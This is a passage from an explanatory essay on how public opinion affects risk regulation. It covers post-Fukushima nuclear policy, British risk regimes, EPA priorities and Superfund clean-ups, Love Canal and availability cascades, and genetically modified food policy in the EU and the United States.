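An accident is most likely to change policy where the public is already almost evenly divided. A government can ignore a fall in support for nuclear power from 80 to 70 percent, but after a fall from 55 to 45, supporters are no longer the majority. Swiss opinion was closely divided before Fukushima. In February 2011, a month before the accident, voters in the canton of Bern backed a new reactor by just 51 to 49 percent.

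Most Germans already opposed the government's nuclear policy before the accident, so Fukushima did not change the majority view. It made the issue far more salient and turned the government's own supporters against its policy just before an election. The opposition parties were ready to benefit, and Merkel could return to the old exit law. Without Fukushima, the extension might well have survived, since the CDU/CSU easily won the next national election in 2013.

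The accident's effect on policy can also outlast its effect on opinion. Support for nuclear power recovered within about a decade, but a closed reactor is expensive or impossible to reopen, and a new one takes many years to build. Governments that waited before closing reactors could still respond when opinion changed again. The German government followed public opinion when it decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, but when it closed the last reactors in 2023, most Germans opposed the closure.

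## Expert regulators and public fear of risk

Elected politicians decided whether to close nuclear plants after Fukushima, but unelected officials make most decisions about everyday hazards, such as how much pesticide may remain on an apple or how clean the soil at an old dump must be. Public opinion can still influence these officials, who depend on legislators for their statutes and budgets, read the same news as everyone else, and will be blamed if something goes wrong.

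### Nine British regimes

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin asked why the British state controls some risks tightly and others hardly at all. They compared nine risk regulation regimes. A regime is the whole set of rules, bodies and practices a state uses to control one risk. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* lists the risks as attacks by dangerous dogs, radon at home and at work, benzene in the open air and at work, reoffending by released paedophiles, accidents on local roads, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and benzene, a pollutant from vehicle exhausts, can both cause cancer.

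The book considers three explanations for the differences. If the state is correcting market failure, it should act only where people cannot protect themselves by shopping around, moving away or suing, and it should do no more than fill that gap. If it is responding to opinion, it should do most about the risks that worry the public most. If it is serving organised interests, its rules should suit the best-organised firms, professions and campaigners.

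In *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) tested the market-failure explanation on the regulation of dogs, radon in homes, pesticide residues and benzene in the open air. They compared how much the state would need to do to gather information, set standards and change behaviour with what it did. For example, a household can test its own air for radon, but people cannot avoid breathing the benzene on their street, so the state should do more about benzene. Only the regime for dogs fitted the explanation, and only partly. The state sometimes did more than the explanation predicted and sometimes less.

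Until the 1990s, Britain collected little or no information on how much benzene was in the air and set no legal limit, although scientists had known for about two decades that it caused cancer. One person interviewed for *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) said that benzene had reached the agenda only because a petrochemical company that opposed plans to reduce lead in petrol argued that doing so would increase benzene emissions.

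The state regulated drinking water more strictly than seems necessary to correct a market failure. A 1980 European law limited pesticides to 0.1 parts per billion, which is practically zero. The British government's scientific advisers thought most breaches of the limit were harmless, yet water companies spent about £2 billion complying with it in the decade after 1989.

To test the opinion explanation, the researchers looked at how prominent each risk was in the media. Lodge's *Risk, Regulation and Crisis* (2011) reports that they found little evidence that prominence was related to the kind of regime. But Hood and colleagues concluded in their article on the four regimes that both public opinion and organised interests had shaped them, sometimes in opposite directions. These opposing influences could hide the effect of opinion in a simple comparison.

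The regulation of pesticides in food shows how expert regulators and public fear of risk can conflict. The government began testing food systematically in 1988, when public concern was growing, but it withheld the names of the shops and suppliers whose food it tested. It cited commercial confidentiality until 1999, when it decided to publish the names. Even then, suppliers had at least eight weeks' notice and could say they had already fixed the problem.

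Opinion may also affect one part of a regime but not another. Children face a far greater risk of sexual abuse from relatives than from strangers, but public debate in the 1990s focused on strangers with criminal records. A 1997 law required the police to keep a register of sex offenders' names and addresses. The public also wanted to know where offenders lived, but the authorities resisted, partly because they feared that vigilantes would drive offenders into hiding.

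Nine regimes in one country are too few to measure how much each explanation matters, and the explanations often predict the same thing. For example, Parliament restricted four types of dog in the summer of 1991, after newspapers had reported attacks throughout the spring. The law fits the opinion explanation, but it fits the market-failure explanation equally well, since a passer-by cannot tell which dog will bite.

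### Avoiding blame

Hood and Rothstein also studied what agencies do when outsiders demand more openness. Of the six regimes they examined, only those for benzene, pesticide residues and released offenders had come under growing pressure. They considered whether organisations would comply, carry on as before while appearing to change, or retreat in stages until they accepted the new values.

All three patterns occurred, but the most consistent motive was to limit blame. Hood and Rothstein found six ways of doing so.

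| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Delay | Some EU governments took years to report pesticide levels in drinking water |
| Deny the problem | British ministers said that most breaches of the pesticide limit were no danger to health |
| Share or move responsibility | Central government made local councils responsible for assessing air quality |
| Withdraw a service | A few councils refused to house released offenders |
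| Follow written procedures | Police and probation officers used checklists to assess offenders |
| Answer critics in advance | Agencies explained to residents how they managed offenders, without saying who they were |

A government can also set a target that it expects to meet without doing much. In 1997 Britain adopted an objective of 5 parts per billion for benzene, to take effect in 2004. Officials expected cleaner engines and fuels to bring levels down by then. A count of new standards would include this one as a response to public concern about air pollution, even though it required little of drivers or officials.

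Drinking water was the only clear case in which secrecy gave way to openness. While the state owned the water suppliers, ministers told them they could exceed the European pesticide limit. After privatisation in England and Wales in 1989, ministers no longer had to answer for the suppliers' failures, and new rules required the companies to publish their results. The companies had little reason to object, because they could pass all compliance costs on to customers who had no other supplier.

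Fear of blame can make officials more cautious than the evidence warrants. Police and probation officers classed many released offenders as "high risk" to protect themselves in case one reoffended, which left housing officials with more people who were hard to place. But the same fear led police, probation and social services to share information they had previously kept to themselves, which probably made children safer.

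This evidence comes from interviews and documents on three regimes, and officials' motives are partly a matter of interpretation. For example, a checklist protects an official from blame, but it may also be the best way to assess an offender. The pressure in these cases was for more openness, so they are only indirect evidence of how agencies respond when people want stricter rules. Still, they show why an unelected official might care what the public thinks. Risk&Regulation (2006) makes a similar point by separating risks to society from "institutional risks", the threats that a failure poses to the regulator's own legitimacy.

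### Measuring how agencies respond

Public attention appears to affect some agency decisions directly. Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs faster when the diseases they treated received more media coverage and had richer patient groups. Public pressure therefore does not always make regulators stricter. Patients who want a medicine may press the agency sooner and more forcefully than people who fear its side effects.

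A public outcry may prompt an agency to act without determining which action it takes. Lodge collected 1,175 claims from newspapers about food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States, including spoiled meat and contaminated spinach and peanuts. In all three countries, people mostly demanded tighter control from above. Regulators' responses varied much more and matched these demands only to a limited extent. Newspaper claims come from politicians and interest groups as well as ordinary citizens, so the study compares regulators' responses with public debate rather than public opinion.

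British researchers have applied the thermostatic model to government departments and their services. In *Penal Populism and the Public Thermostat*, Jennings, Farrall and colleagues (2017) found that the British public notices when crime rises or falls, and that patterns of imprisonment respond to public support for toughness. Public opinion could have affected imprisonment through judges, although they are not elected in Britain, or through Parliament, which writes the sentencing laws they apply.

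The result may also depend on which of an agency's activities researchers measure. Jennings (2007), in *At No Serious Risk?*, examined the Home Office's handling of asylum claims from 1994 to 2004. Refusals moved closely with the other asylum figures, but removals from the country followed them much less closely. An agency can refuse more claims fairly quickly, while deporting people takes staff, flights and another government's consent. Surveys had too rarely asked whether people wanted less immigration, so Jennings used the issue's salience instead, which does not show which policy people want.

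### The Environmental Protection Agency ranks its own work

In the mid-1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to rank 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and other losses such as damage to buildings. The resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), is well known in American environmental policy, largely because the agency's priorities did not match its staff's rankings.

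They were closer to the public's. A summary on the environmental website EJnet lists how concerned people were about various problems, according to opinion polls:

| Public concern | Problems |
|---|---|
| High | Chemical waste disposal, water pollution, chemical plant accidents, air pollution from chemical plants |
| Medium | Oil spills, workers' exposure to chemicals, pesticides, contaminated drinking water |
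| Low | Indoor air pollution, consumer products, global warming |

The staff judged hazardous waste sites to be a relatively low risk, but the sites received a great deal of public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less of both, though the staff thought them more dangerous.

Much of the public's influence on the EPA probably came through Congress, which passed laws on the problems that voters feared and required the agency to carry them out, so EPA officials need not have been reading polls. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, attributed part of the mismatch to about a dozen environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left the agency little freedom to move money to bigger risks. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also blamed political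 and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

The mismatch is also weaker evidence of misplaced effort than it looks. The staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem that a programme had successfully controlled would rank low. *Unfinished Business* warned that some risks might be low because of the agency's attention. To decide where to spend its next dollar, the EPA would need to know how much risk that dollar could remove, which a ranking of problems does not show.

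*Unfinished Business* nevertheless remained part of political debate for years. EPA Administrator William Reilly took up the question of priorities in 1990, and EPA Journal (1991) discussed whether Congress and the agency should rely more on comparisons of risk. People who wanted a cost–benefit test for every environmental rule cited the report to support their case.

### What the Superfund clean-ups were worth

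Hazardous waste offers a more exact test, because the EPA estimates the risk at each site before deciding what to do. Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up abandoned toxic-waste sites. Viscusi and Hamilton (1996), in *Cleaning Up Superfund*, called hazardous waste the American public's top environmental concern and put the average cost of a clean-up at $25.7 million.

Hamilton and Viscusi's *How costly is "clean"?* (1999) estimates how many cancers clean-ups would prevent at a sample of 150 Superfund sites. At most sites the figure was below 0.1, so ten such clean-ups, which would cost $257 million at the average cost, would together prevent less than one case. Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that the cost per case prevented was above $100 million at 101 of the 145 sites where a clean-up would prevent any cancer. Hamilton and Viscusi's book *Calculating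 Risks?* estimates that the most effective 5 percent of the spending would prevent over 99 percent of the cancers.

The estimates are so low partly because only 14 of the 150 sites had residents. The EPA based its decisions on the risk to a person who might one day live on a site, and did not multiply that risk by the number of people exposed.

Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, tried to explain the level of risk the EPA chose to leave at each of 130 sites. If regulators wanted to prevent as many cancers as possible with the money available, they would be strictest where many people were exposed and a clean-up was cheap. If they shared the public's errors about risk, their decisions would also depend on factors such as how familiar a chemical was. If they responded to political pressure, they would be stricter where residents were politically active, which the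 researchers measured partly by voter turnout.

Political factors and biased perceptions explained most of the differences in the targets. The regulators' choices were consistent with two errors, anchoring (staying too close to the first number one sees) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). Regulators also treated risks to possible future residents like risks to current residents. Politics affected cost most at the least efficient clean-ups.

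Another study suggests that the EPA was more careful with money. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper examined decisions at more than 100 sites and found that the agency preferred permanent solutions, such as burning contaminated soil, but limited how much it would pay for them. At larger sites it would pay up to about $40 million more to burn the soil than to contain it. They found little evidence that the surrounding community's social and economic make-up affected this choice.

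Both results can be true, because an agency can choose the cheaper of two ways to clean a site even when the site endangers almost nobody, and a community's income is different from its political activity. But the first study's charge of bias needs some qualification. A 1986 law required the EPA to prefer permanent clean-ups, and Congress passed it after accusing the Reagan administration of being too lenient with polluters. Elected politicians therefore required some of what looks like the regulator's error.

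Residents' demands did not necessarily come from fear either. Hamilton and Viscusi studied house prices near Superfund sites in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and found that homes closer to the sites sold for less. The discount implied that buyers valued preventing one death at about $5 million, according to a review by the Independent Institute. For example, if buyers demand $500 off a house that carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the discounts on 10,000 such houses add up to $5 million, and the expected number of deaths is one.

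People who valued their own safety at that rate would not pay for a typical clean-up themselves. They could still sensibly ask the government for one, because companies and taxpayers elsewhere would pay most of the cost. So a politically active town that wins an expensive clean-up may understand the risk accurately.

### Availability cascades and Love Canal

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein tried to explain how a hazard comes to frighten a whole country. An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and so more people repeat it. It combines the availability heuristic with two social processes.

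One of these is learning from other people. Suppose that each family on a street has some evidence about whether the ground is dangerous, and that the evidence is right 60 percent of the time. The first two families have evidence of danger and say so. The third family has evidence of safety, but it sees that two families disagree with its own evidence, so it agrees with them. Every later family does the same, whatever its own evidence. A hundred families may then agree because of only two observations. If the ground is safe, there is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both observations were wrong.

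The other process is concern for reputation. People with doubts keep quiet because they do not want to seem indifferent to sick children, and their silence makes the belief look unanimous. Kuran and Sunstein call the activists, journalists and others who deliberately start or feed such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste in an unfinished canal there in the 1940s and early 1950s, and the city later built a school and houses around it. In 1978 a local newspaper investigated leaks, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours. That August the state declared an emergency and moved more than 200 families.

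In May 1980 the EPA released a small study, with no proper comparison group, that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Two days later, residents held two EPA officials in a house for several hours. Two days after that, President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. Congress passed the Superfund law in December. Kuran and Sunstein see this as a cascade that turned a local scare into a national programme.

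Sunstein later wrote that "it remains unproven" that the contamination ever posed significant risks to anyone (quoted in a review of *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Much of the later research supports this. A federal study found no excess of chromosome damage, and the state found that former residents' overall cancer rates were about normal. But state researchers found more premature births than expected among babies born there before the evacuation, and a few thousand residents are too few to rule out a modest increase in a rare disease.

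The cascade theory explains well why concern about Love Canal spread so fast. Families who believe their neighbours usually do so to avoid having to investigate for themselves. The theory is less useful for deciding whether the concern was justified, because a true warning would spread in the same way. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a danger that officials have neglected. Calling the reaction to Love Canal a mistake would require medical evidence, most of which nobody had in 1978.

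### Whether experts should decide

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, wanted to protect regulators from this kind of pressure. *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) describes a cycle in which a frightened public demands action, Congress passes rigid laws, and agencies spend enormous sums trying to remove the last traces of a hazard. Breyer's best-known example is a New Hampshire waste site that was already mostly clean. The remaining work cost $9.3 million and would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children played.

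Breyer proposed a small group of respected civil servants who would compare risks across agencies, with enough independence to move money from small dangers to large ones. Sunstein reached a similar position by arguing that agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of each rule so that they do not set priorities based on vivid stories. The moral case for both proposals is strong. Money the government spends on a harmless swamp could prevent deaths elsewhere, and the people it would save matter just as much even if no newspaper has written about them.

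Paul Slovic and others reply that a count of expected deaths leaves out things people reasonably care about. Besides the qualities Slovic linked to dread, *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, by Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein, lists whether people chose the risk and whether those who bear it also share the benefits. For example, a skier has chosen to take a risk and a child who lives beside a dump has not, even if both face the same chance of death.

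The experts' numbers also depend on judgements. Pollak (1996), in *Government Risk Regulation*, argues that scientists know too little about most hazards for risk assessment to be very scientific, so it relies on conventions that reflect policy choices and cultural values. The price economists put on a life is one example. If they derive it from what people pay for safety, as in Grand Rapids, it tends to be lower in poor neighbourhoods, and a cost–benefit test could lead regulators to favour clean-ups in richer ones.

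Experts can also worry too little about a risk. Henry Rothstein's *Neglected Risk Regulation* (2002) examined British controls on radon at work, chemicals in food packaging, and cattle offal that might carry mad cow disease. According to a summary by CARR, a research centre at the London School of Economics, it found that institutions can make their own inspectors less aware of a risk, which can lead to poor enforcement. British ministers spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans.

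In *Fear of democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued against Sunstein that people's beliefs about danger express their ideas of a good society, so disputes about guns or nuclear power are partly disputes about how to live. They argued that a government takes a side without admitting it when it treats such beliefs as errors and leaves the decision to experts. Sunstein replied the same year, in *Misfearing*, that governments should respect people's values but need not respect their factual mistakes. For example, banning a chemical that a community wrongly believes causes cancer would not protect anyone.

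The same decision can look like a mistake to one person and a value judgment to another. When the EPA gave future residents of a waste site the same weight as present ones, Viscusi and Hamilton counted this as a failure to distinguish real from hypothetical risks. Someone else might call it a decision to leave the land fit for the next generation.

A clean-up that costs $25.7 million and prevents 0.1 cancers costs $257 million per cancer prevented. If preventing an ordinary death is worth $5 million, preventing a cancer from toxic waste would have to be worth as much as preventing about 50 ordinary deaths to justify the expense. Many people would give extra weight to a death caused by someone else's carelessness, but probably few would give it that much. Also counting other illnesses and damage to groundwater would lower the required weight, perhaps by a lot at some sites.

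This kind of calculation suits Sunstein's approach because it lets people see and argue about a disputed value. It gives less support to Breyer's, because the calculation needs a weight, and officials protected from the public have no special knowledge of what weight the public would choose. Officials insulated from voters are also still open to other influences, and a small expert body that works out of sight is close to the quiet politics in which organised business does best.

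## Political institutions: the case of genetically modified food

Officials who know what the public wants, and agree with it, may still be unable to deliver it. Political institutions determine whose consent a policy needs and what happens when those people disagree. Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops whose genes scientists have altered, most often to help the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. Europe and the United States have dealt with the same GM crops through very different institutions, so comparing them shows these effects well.

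### Two kinds of friction

A coalition government needs several parties to agree before it acts. A system of separated powers, such as the American one, needs the legislature and a separately elected president to agree. Both arrangements make policy harder to change, so one might expect both to weaken the link between opinion and policy.

Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, compared total government spending in 17 democracies with surveys from 1985 to 2006. They scored opinion from −100 (everyone strongly favours spending cuts) to +100 (everyone strongly opposes them). The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points faster spending grew in the year after a score that was 10 points higher.

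| | Weak executive | Medium | Dominant executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Many parties | 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.72 |

Only the top row and the 0.83 are statistically significant. On these estimates, spending follows opinion most closely where there are few parties and the legislature can check the executive, as in the United States. Britain, with few parties and a dominant executive, responds less. Israel and Italy, with many parties and weak executives, hardly respond.

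The estimates are based on 28 observations from 13 countries. None of these countries had both many parties and a dominant executive, so the estimate for that combination, in the bottom right corner, is an extrapolation. When Wlezien and Soroka tested the two institutions separately, neither had a statistically significant effect.

Maedgen and Wlezien (2024), in *Institutional Friction and Policy Responsiveness*, found the same pattern in 18 countries, with up to five surveys in each, which makes it more credible. They concluded that countries with proportional elections respond less mostly because of friction within coalitions. Coalition partners are bound by an agreement they made before opinion changed. They think separated powers help because a president may misread the public or follow personal convictions, and an independent legislature can then push policy back towards what people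 want.

These results may not extend to laws on technology. A government has to pass a budget every year, so the president and Congress argue over the amount, but it doesn't have to pass a law on a new product, and a disagreement can leave existing policy unchanged. That may be why separated powers seem to improve spending decisions while so many popular bills fail in the Senate. The earlier study of 306 proposals in Denmark, Germany and the UK also found no sign that coalitions responded less to public opinion than single-party governments.

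How parties run themselves may matter too. In *Intra-government democracy and policy responsiveness to public opinion*, Böhmelt and Ezrow (2026) studied welfare policy in 16 European democracies from 1973 to 2018. Governments responded less to the median voter when their parties gave members more say over leaders and policy. Members tend to want what the party's supporters want, and consulting them takes time.

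Federalism can weaken the public's response to policy, because people find it harder to tell what either national or regional governments have done when both make policy. Wlezien and Soroka estimate that when spending rose by one percent of GDP, public support for more spending fell by 2.3 points in fairly centralised countries but only 0.2 points in more federal ones. They accept that this overstates the difference, because their earlier research found that the public does respond to spending in the United States and Canada, which are both federal countries.

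### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

The European Union has required approval for GM crops since 1990. The public paid little attention until 1996, when the first American shipments of GM soybeans arrived a few months after British ministers linked mad cow disease to human deaths. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) describes intense controversies that broke out in several member states at almost the same time. In 1997, about a fifth of Austria's electorate, 1.2 million people, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

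Surveys found widespread unease about GM food. Hellemans reports in *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* that in December 2001, 86 percent of people in the 15 EU member states said GM food should be introduced only if proven safe. Many supporters of GM food would accept that condition, so the figure does not measure opposition. Eurobarometer's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* is a better measure. It surveyed about 30,800 people in 32 countries and found that opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one across the EU.

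The EU approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. Approval needed a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes. The five governments had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block an approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved products when governments failed to agree, but it did not.

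The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's general halt on approving genetically modified (GM) products and about bans on particular products in six member states. A panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay and that the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether GM food was safe.

Trade law therefore limited how far governments could follow their voters, since public opposition is not a legal reason for a ban. In practice, the ruling changed little. The EU had already resumed approvals after passing the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments wanted. Some national bans also survived, partly because governments protected each other. In 2005 a qualified majority of ministers had rejected the Commission's attempt to lift eight of them.

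### Deadlock and the Commission

Since approvals resumed, applications have gone first to the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses the risk. If its opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts an approval and national experts vote on it. If there is no qualified majority for or against it, more senior government representatives vote. If they don't reach a qualified majority either, the Commission may approve the crop itself.

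EU member states rarely reached a qualified majority when they voted on authorizing genetically engineered crops. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) records 61 expert votes and 57 higher-level votes from 2003 to 2015. The experts reached a qualified majority once, and the higher level never did.

In February 2014, a large majority of EU governments failed to block a GM maize called 1507. Nineteen of the 28 opposed letting farmers grow it, five supported it and four abstained. Greens/EFA's *Council opposition to GM maize authorisation must be recognised by EU Commission* pointed to the majority against and called on the Commission to withdraw the proposal. But the 19 had only 210 of the 352 weighted votes, and rejection needed 260. The four that abstained had 65, so they could have defeated the maize by voting no. One of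 them was Germany, whose governing parties disagreed about the maize, and that disagreement contributed to the deadlock in Brussels.

The Commission never approved 1507 maize for cultivation. By 2015 the EU had authorised 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, according to Smart and colleagues. The United States had approved 115 for cultivation by 2014. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy, and the resulting meat and milk need no GM label. Public opposition has therefore kept most European farmers from growing GM crops and most supermarkets from stocking GM-labelled food, but it has not stopped the imports that few shoppers notice.

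This arrangement may suit governments, because a minister can vote against a crop, tell voters so, and leave the Commission to approve the feed that farmers need. The Commission grew tired of taking the blame. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017) report in *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement* that the deadlock helped prompt the Commission's proposal that year to change the voting rules. The proposal would have stopped counting abstentions and made each government's vote public, but it stalled.

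### Whether governments voted with their publics

Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, examined every GM application that ministers voted on between 2004 and 2014. Public opinion in a country significantly influenced how its minister voted, as did party politics and the interests of particular industries.

The votes depended much more on the country than on the crop. Smart and colleagues found that Austria and Croatia opposed every application at the higher level and the Netherlands supported every one, while the type of crop and its intended use made no apparent difference. A government that judged each crop on its risks would probably have varied its vote more. This pattern would be expected if governments followed stable national attitudes, but also if they followed their farmers or organic food producers, whose interests are stable too.

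Research on other EU decisions supports the idea that domestic opinion matters. *Government responsiveness in the European Union* (Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, 2017) found that governments respond to domestic opinion when they vote on EU laws. *Governing Europe for the people* (Wratil) found that on left–right issues they respond most when a national election is near. Although voters can't vote out the Commission, they can punish their own government for an EU vote.

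However, a minister's vote shows only a government's position, which may differ from the policy that results. Even if every government had voted as its public wanted, the votes could still have ended in deadlock, followed by an approval that most Europeans opposed. Studies that measure responsiveness by votes in the Council of Ministers would count this as a success.

### The opt-out of 2015

In 2015 the EU let member states ban a GM crop from their own fields even if the EU had approved it. They could cite reasons such as farm policy or land use and did not have to show that the crop was dangerous.

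Letting places decide separately can give more people what they want. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 80 percent of people in one and 40 percent in the other oppose growing a GM crop. A ban in both would satisfy 60 percent of people overall. If each country followed its own majority, 80 percent would be satisfied in the first and 60 percent in the second, or 70 percent overall. The gain shrinks if one country's choice affects the other, for example if pollen blows across the border.

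Within months, 17 countries and parts of two others had opted out. They included the Netherlands, which had supported every application, so a government can evidently think a crop is safe enough for Europe and still not want it grown at home.

Smart and colleagues doubted that the opt-out would end the deadlock, because votes followed national attitudes, which the opt-out did not change. The Commission also proposed an opt-out for the use of imported GM food and feed. The European Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75, partly because national bans on imports would have broken up the EU's single market. Federal arrangements can accommodate differences of opinion about what farmers grow more easily than about what shops sell.

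### New genomic techniques

New genomic techniques, such as CRISPR, reopened the question of which plants the EU should regulate as genetically modified. These techniques can make small changes to a plant's own genes that might also have arisen through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM law of 2001 covered such plants. Neither voters nor ministers had chosen this policy for gene editing, but the ruling made it the status quo, and changing it required a new law.

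That took eight years. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that divide plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could have occurred through conventional breeding. Once regulators confirm that a plant qualifies, the law treats it like a conventional one. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and remain under the existing GM rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament insisted on keeping plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide out of category 1.

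The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply two years later. Food from category 1 plants will need no GM label. Parliament voted for one in 2024 but gave it up in negotiations with the member states. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austria's GM-free food producers, objects in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that this takes away consumers' freedom of choice.

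Slovakia has challenged the regulation at the Court of Justice, and German organic plant breeders have brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farmers' association, wants Austria to join Slovakia's case because Austria voted against the regulation. A government outvoted in Brussels can therefore still represent its public in court, though it has to win on legal grounds.

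### Labelling in the United States

American regulators decided in 1986 to regulate GM crops under existing laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said that GM foods needed no special label. Companies could therefore sell them unlabelled unless the rules changed.

Polls regularly found that around 90 percent of Americans wanted labels on genetically modified food. In a 2015 survey, 80 percent also supported labels on food containing DNA, which is in nearly all food, so many may not have thought much about the issue. Congress did nothing for years, so campaigners turned to the states, about half of which let citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote by collecting signatures.

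Food and biotechnology companies spent heavily against these measures. All four of the main ones failed.

| State | Opponents' spending compared with supporters' | Vote for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | About 5 to 1 | 48.6% |
| Washington, 2013 | Between 2 and 3 to 1 | 48.9% |
| Colorado, 2014 | More than 15 to 1 | 34.5% |
| Oregon, 2014 | Between 2 and 3 to 1 | 49.97% |

In California, opponents of a ballot measure to require labeling of genetically modified food spent about $46 million. Support for the measure in one poll fell from 61 percent in September to 44 percent in late October, as advertisements warned of higher food prices, lawsuits and arbitrary exemptions. In Washington, opponents of a similar measure spent about $22 million, half of it from a grocery trade association that hid which companies had contributed the money. A court later fined the association $18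 million.

Labelling did worst where opponents had the largest advantage in spending, which suggests that spending affected the results. But there were only four votes, and supporters may have raised little in Colorado because they expected to lose. The campaigns also told voters about costs that the polls had left out. The votes were a better guide to what people wanted than the 90 percent support in the polls if voters changed their minds because they learned something true, but a worse one if the advertisements misled them.

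The wider evidence on citizens' initiatives is mixed. Matsusaka's earlier study of ten prominent issues found that states allowing initiatives were substantially more likely to have the policy the majority wanted, but research on responsiveness over time has found little consistent benefit. An initiative can bypass a reluctant legislature, but as GM labelling shows, organised opponents can still defeat it through a public campaign.

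Labelling did better in some legislatures. Connecticut and Maine passed laws that would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same, so that neither would have to face the industry's lawsuits alone. Vermont, with about 626,000 people, passed a law in 2014 with no such condition. Because separate packaging for one small state is expensive, several large companies, including General Mills, decided to label their products nationwide. For a few months, Vermont's law came close to setting a national policy that most Americans said they wanted.

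Food companies responded to state laws requiring labels on genetically modified food by asking Congress for a single national rule. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked the state laws and left labelling voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, with 48 of the 60 votes it needed. The Senate then negotiated a compromise, which became law that July, four weeks after Vermont's labelling law took effect. It blocked the state laws but made disclosure compulsory. Companies could choose between words, a symbol and a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

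The House's bill was further from what the public wanted than the final law was, so friction between the two chambers moved policy towards public opinion, much as Maedgen and Wlezien would expect. The law matches majority opinion in making disclosure compulsory, but it also allows a code in place of printed words, and 88 percent of respondents preferred printed words in a 2015 poll conducted for supporters of labelling.

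The Department of Agriculture decided much of the remaining detail of the labelling rules. It chose the word "bioengineered", which few shoppers knew, and exempted highly refined foods, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect the altered genes. A government study found that most shoppers had technical trouble using the codes, so the department also let companies offer a text message service. The rules became compulsory in January 2022.

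Retailers and campaigners sued. A federal judge ruled in September 2022 that the text message option did not meet the law's requirements, but left the rules in place. In October 2025 an appeals court held that the department had wrongly exempted highly refined foods, and that the judge should have struck down the rules on codes and text messages. It let the department keep the word "bioengineered". By enforcing the 2016 law, and without consulting polls, the judges moved the labels closer to what campaigners had originally asked for.

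### Why Europe and America diverged

The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones from about 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have generally been stricter since. He gives three reasons for the reversal. European voters demanded more protection after a series of regulatory failures such as the handling of mad cow disease, while American voters became less insistent. European officials also became more sympathetic to strict rules, while Republicans in Washington turned against them. Finally, the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before the evidence of harm is conclusive, while American agencies came to require more scientific proof.

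Vogel's account fits the timing in Europe, where opposition to GM food grew just after the mad cow crisis, but it fits the differences between countries less well. Britain had by far the most mad cow disease, yet its government supported the 1507 maize. Austria found its first infected cow in 2001, four years after the mass petition against genetic engineering. The crisis may have damaged trust in regulators across the whole continent, but that would not explain why some countries were so much more hostile than others.

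Americans were also wary of GM food. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent said it was generally unsafe to eat. Europeans and Americans may have differed less in their opinions than in how much the issue mattered to them. Europeans signed petitions and pressed supermarkets to remove GM products, while most Americans who disliked GM food continued to buy it.

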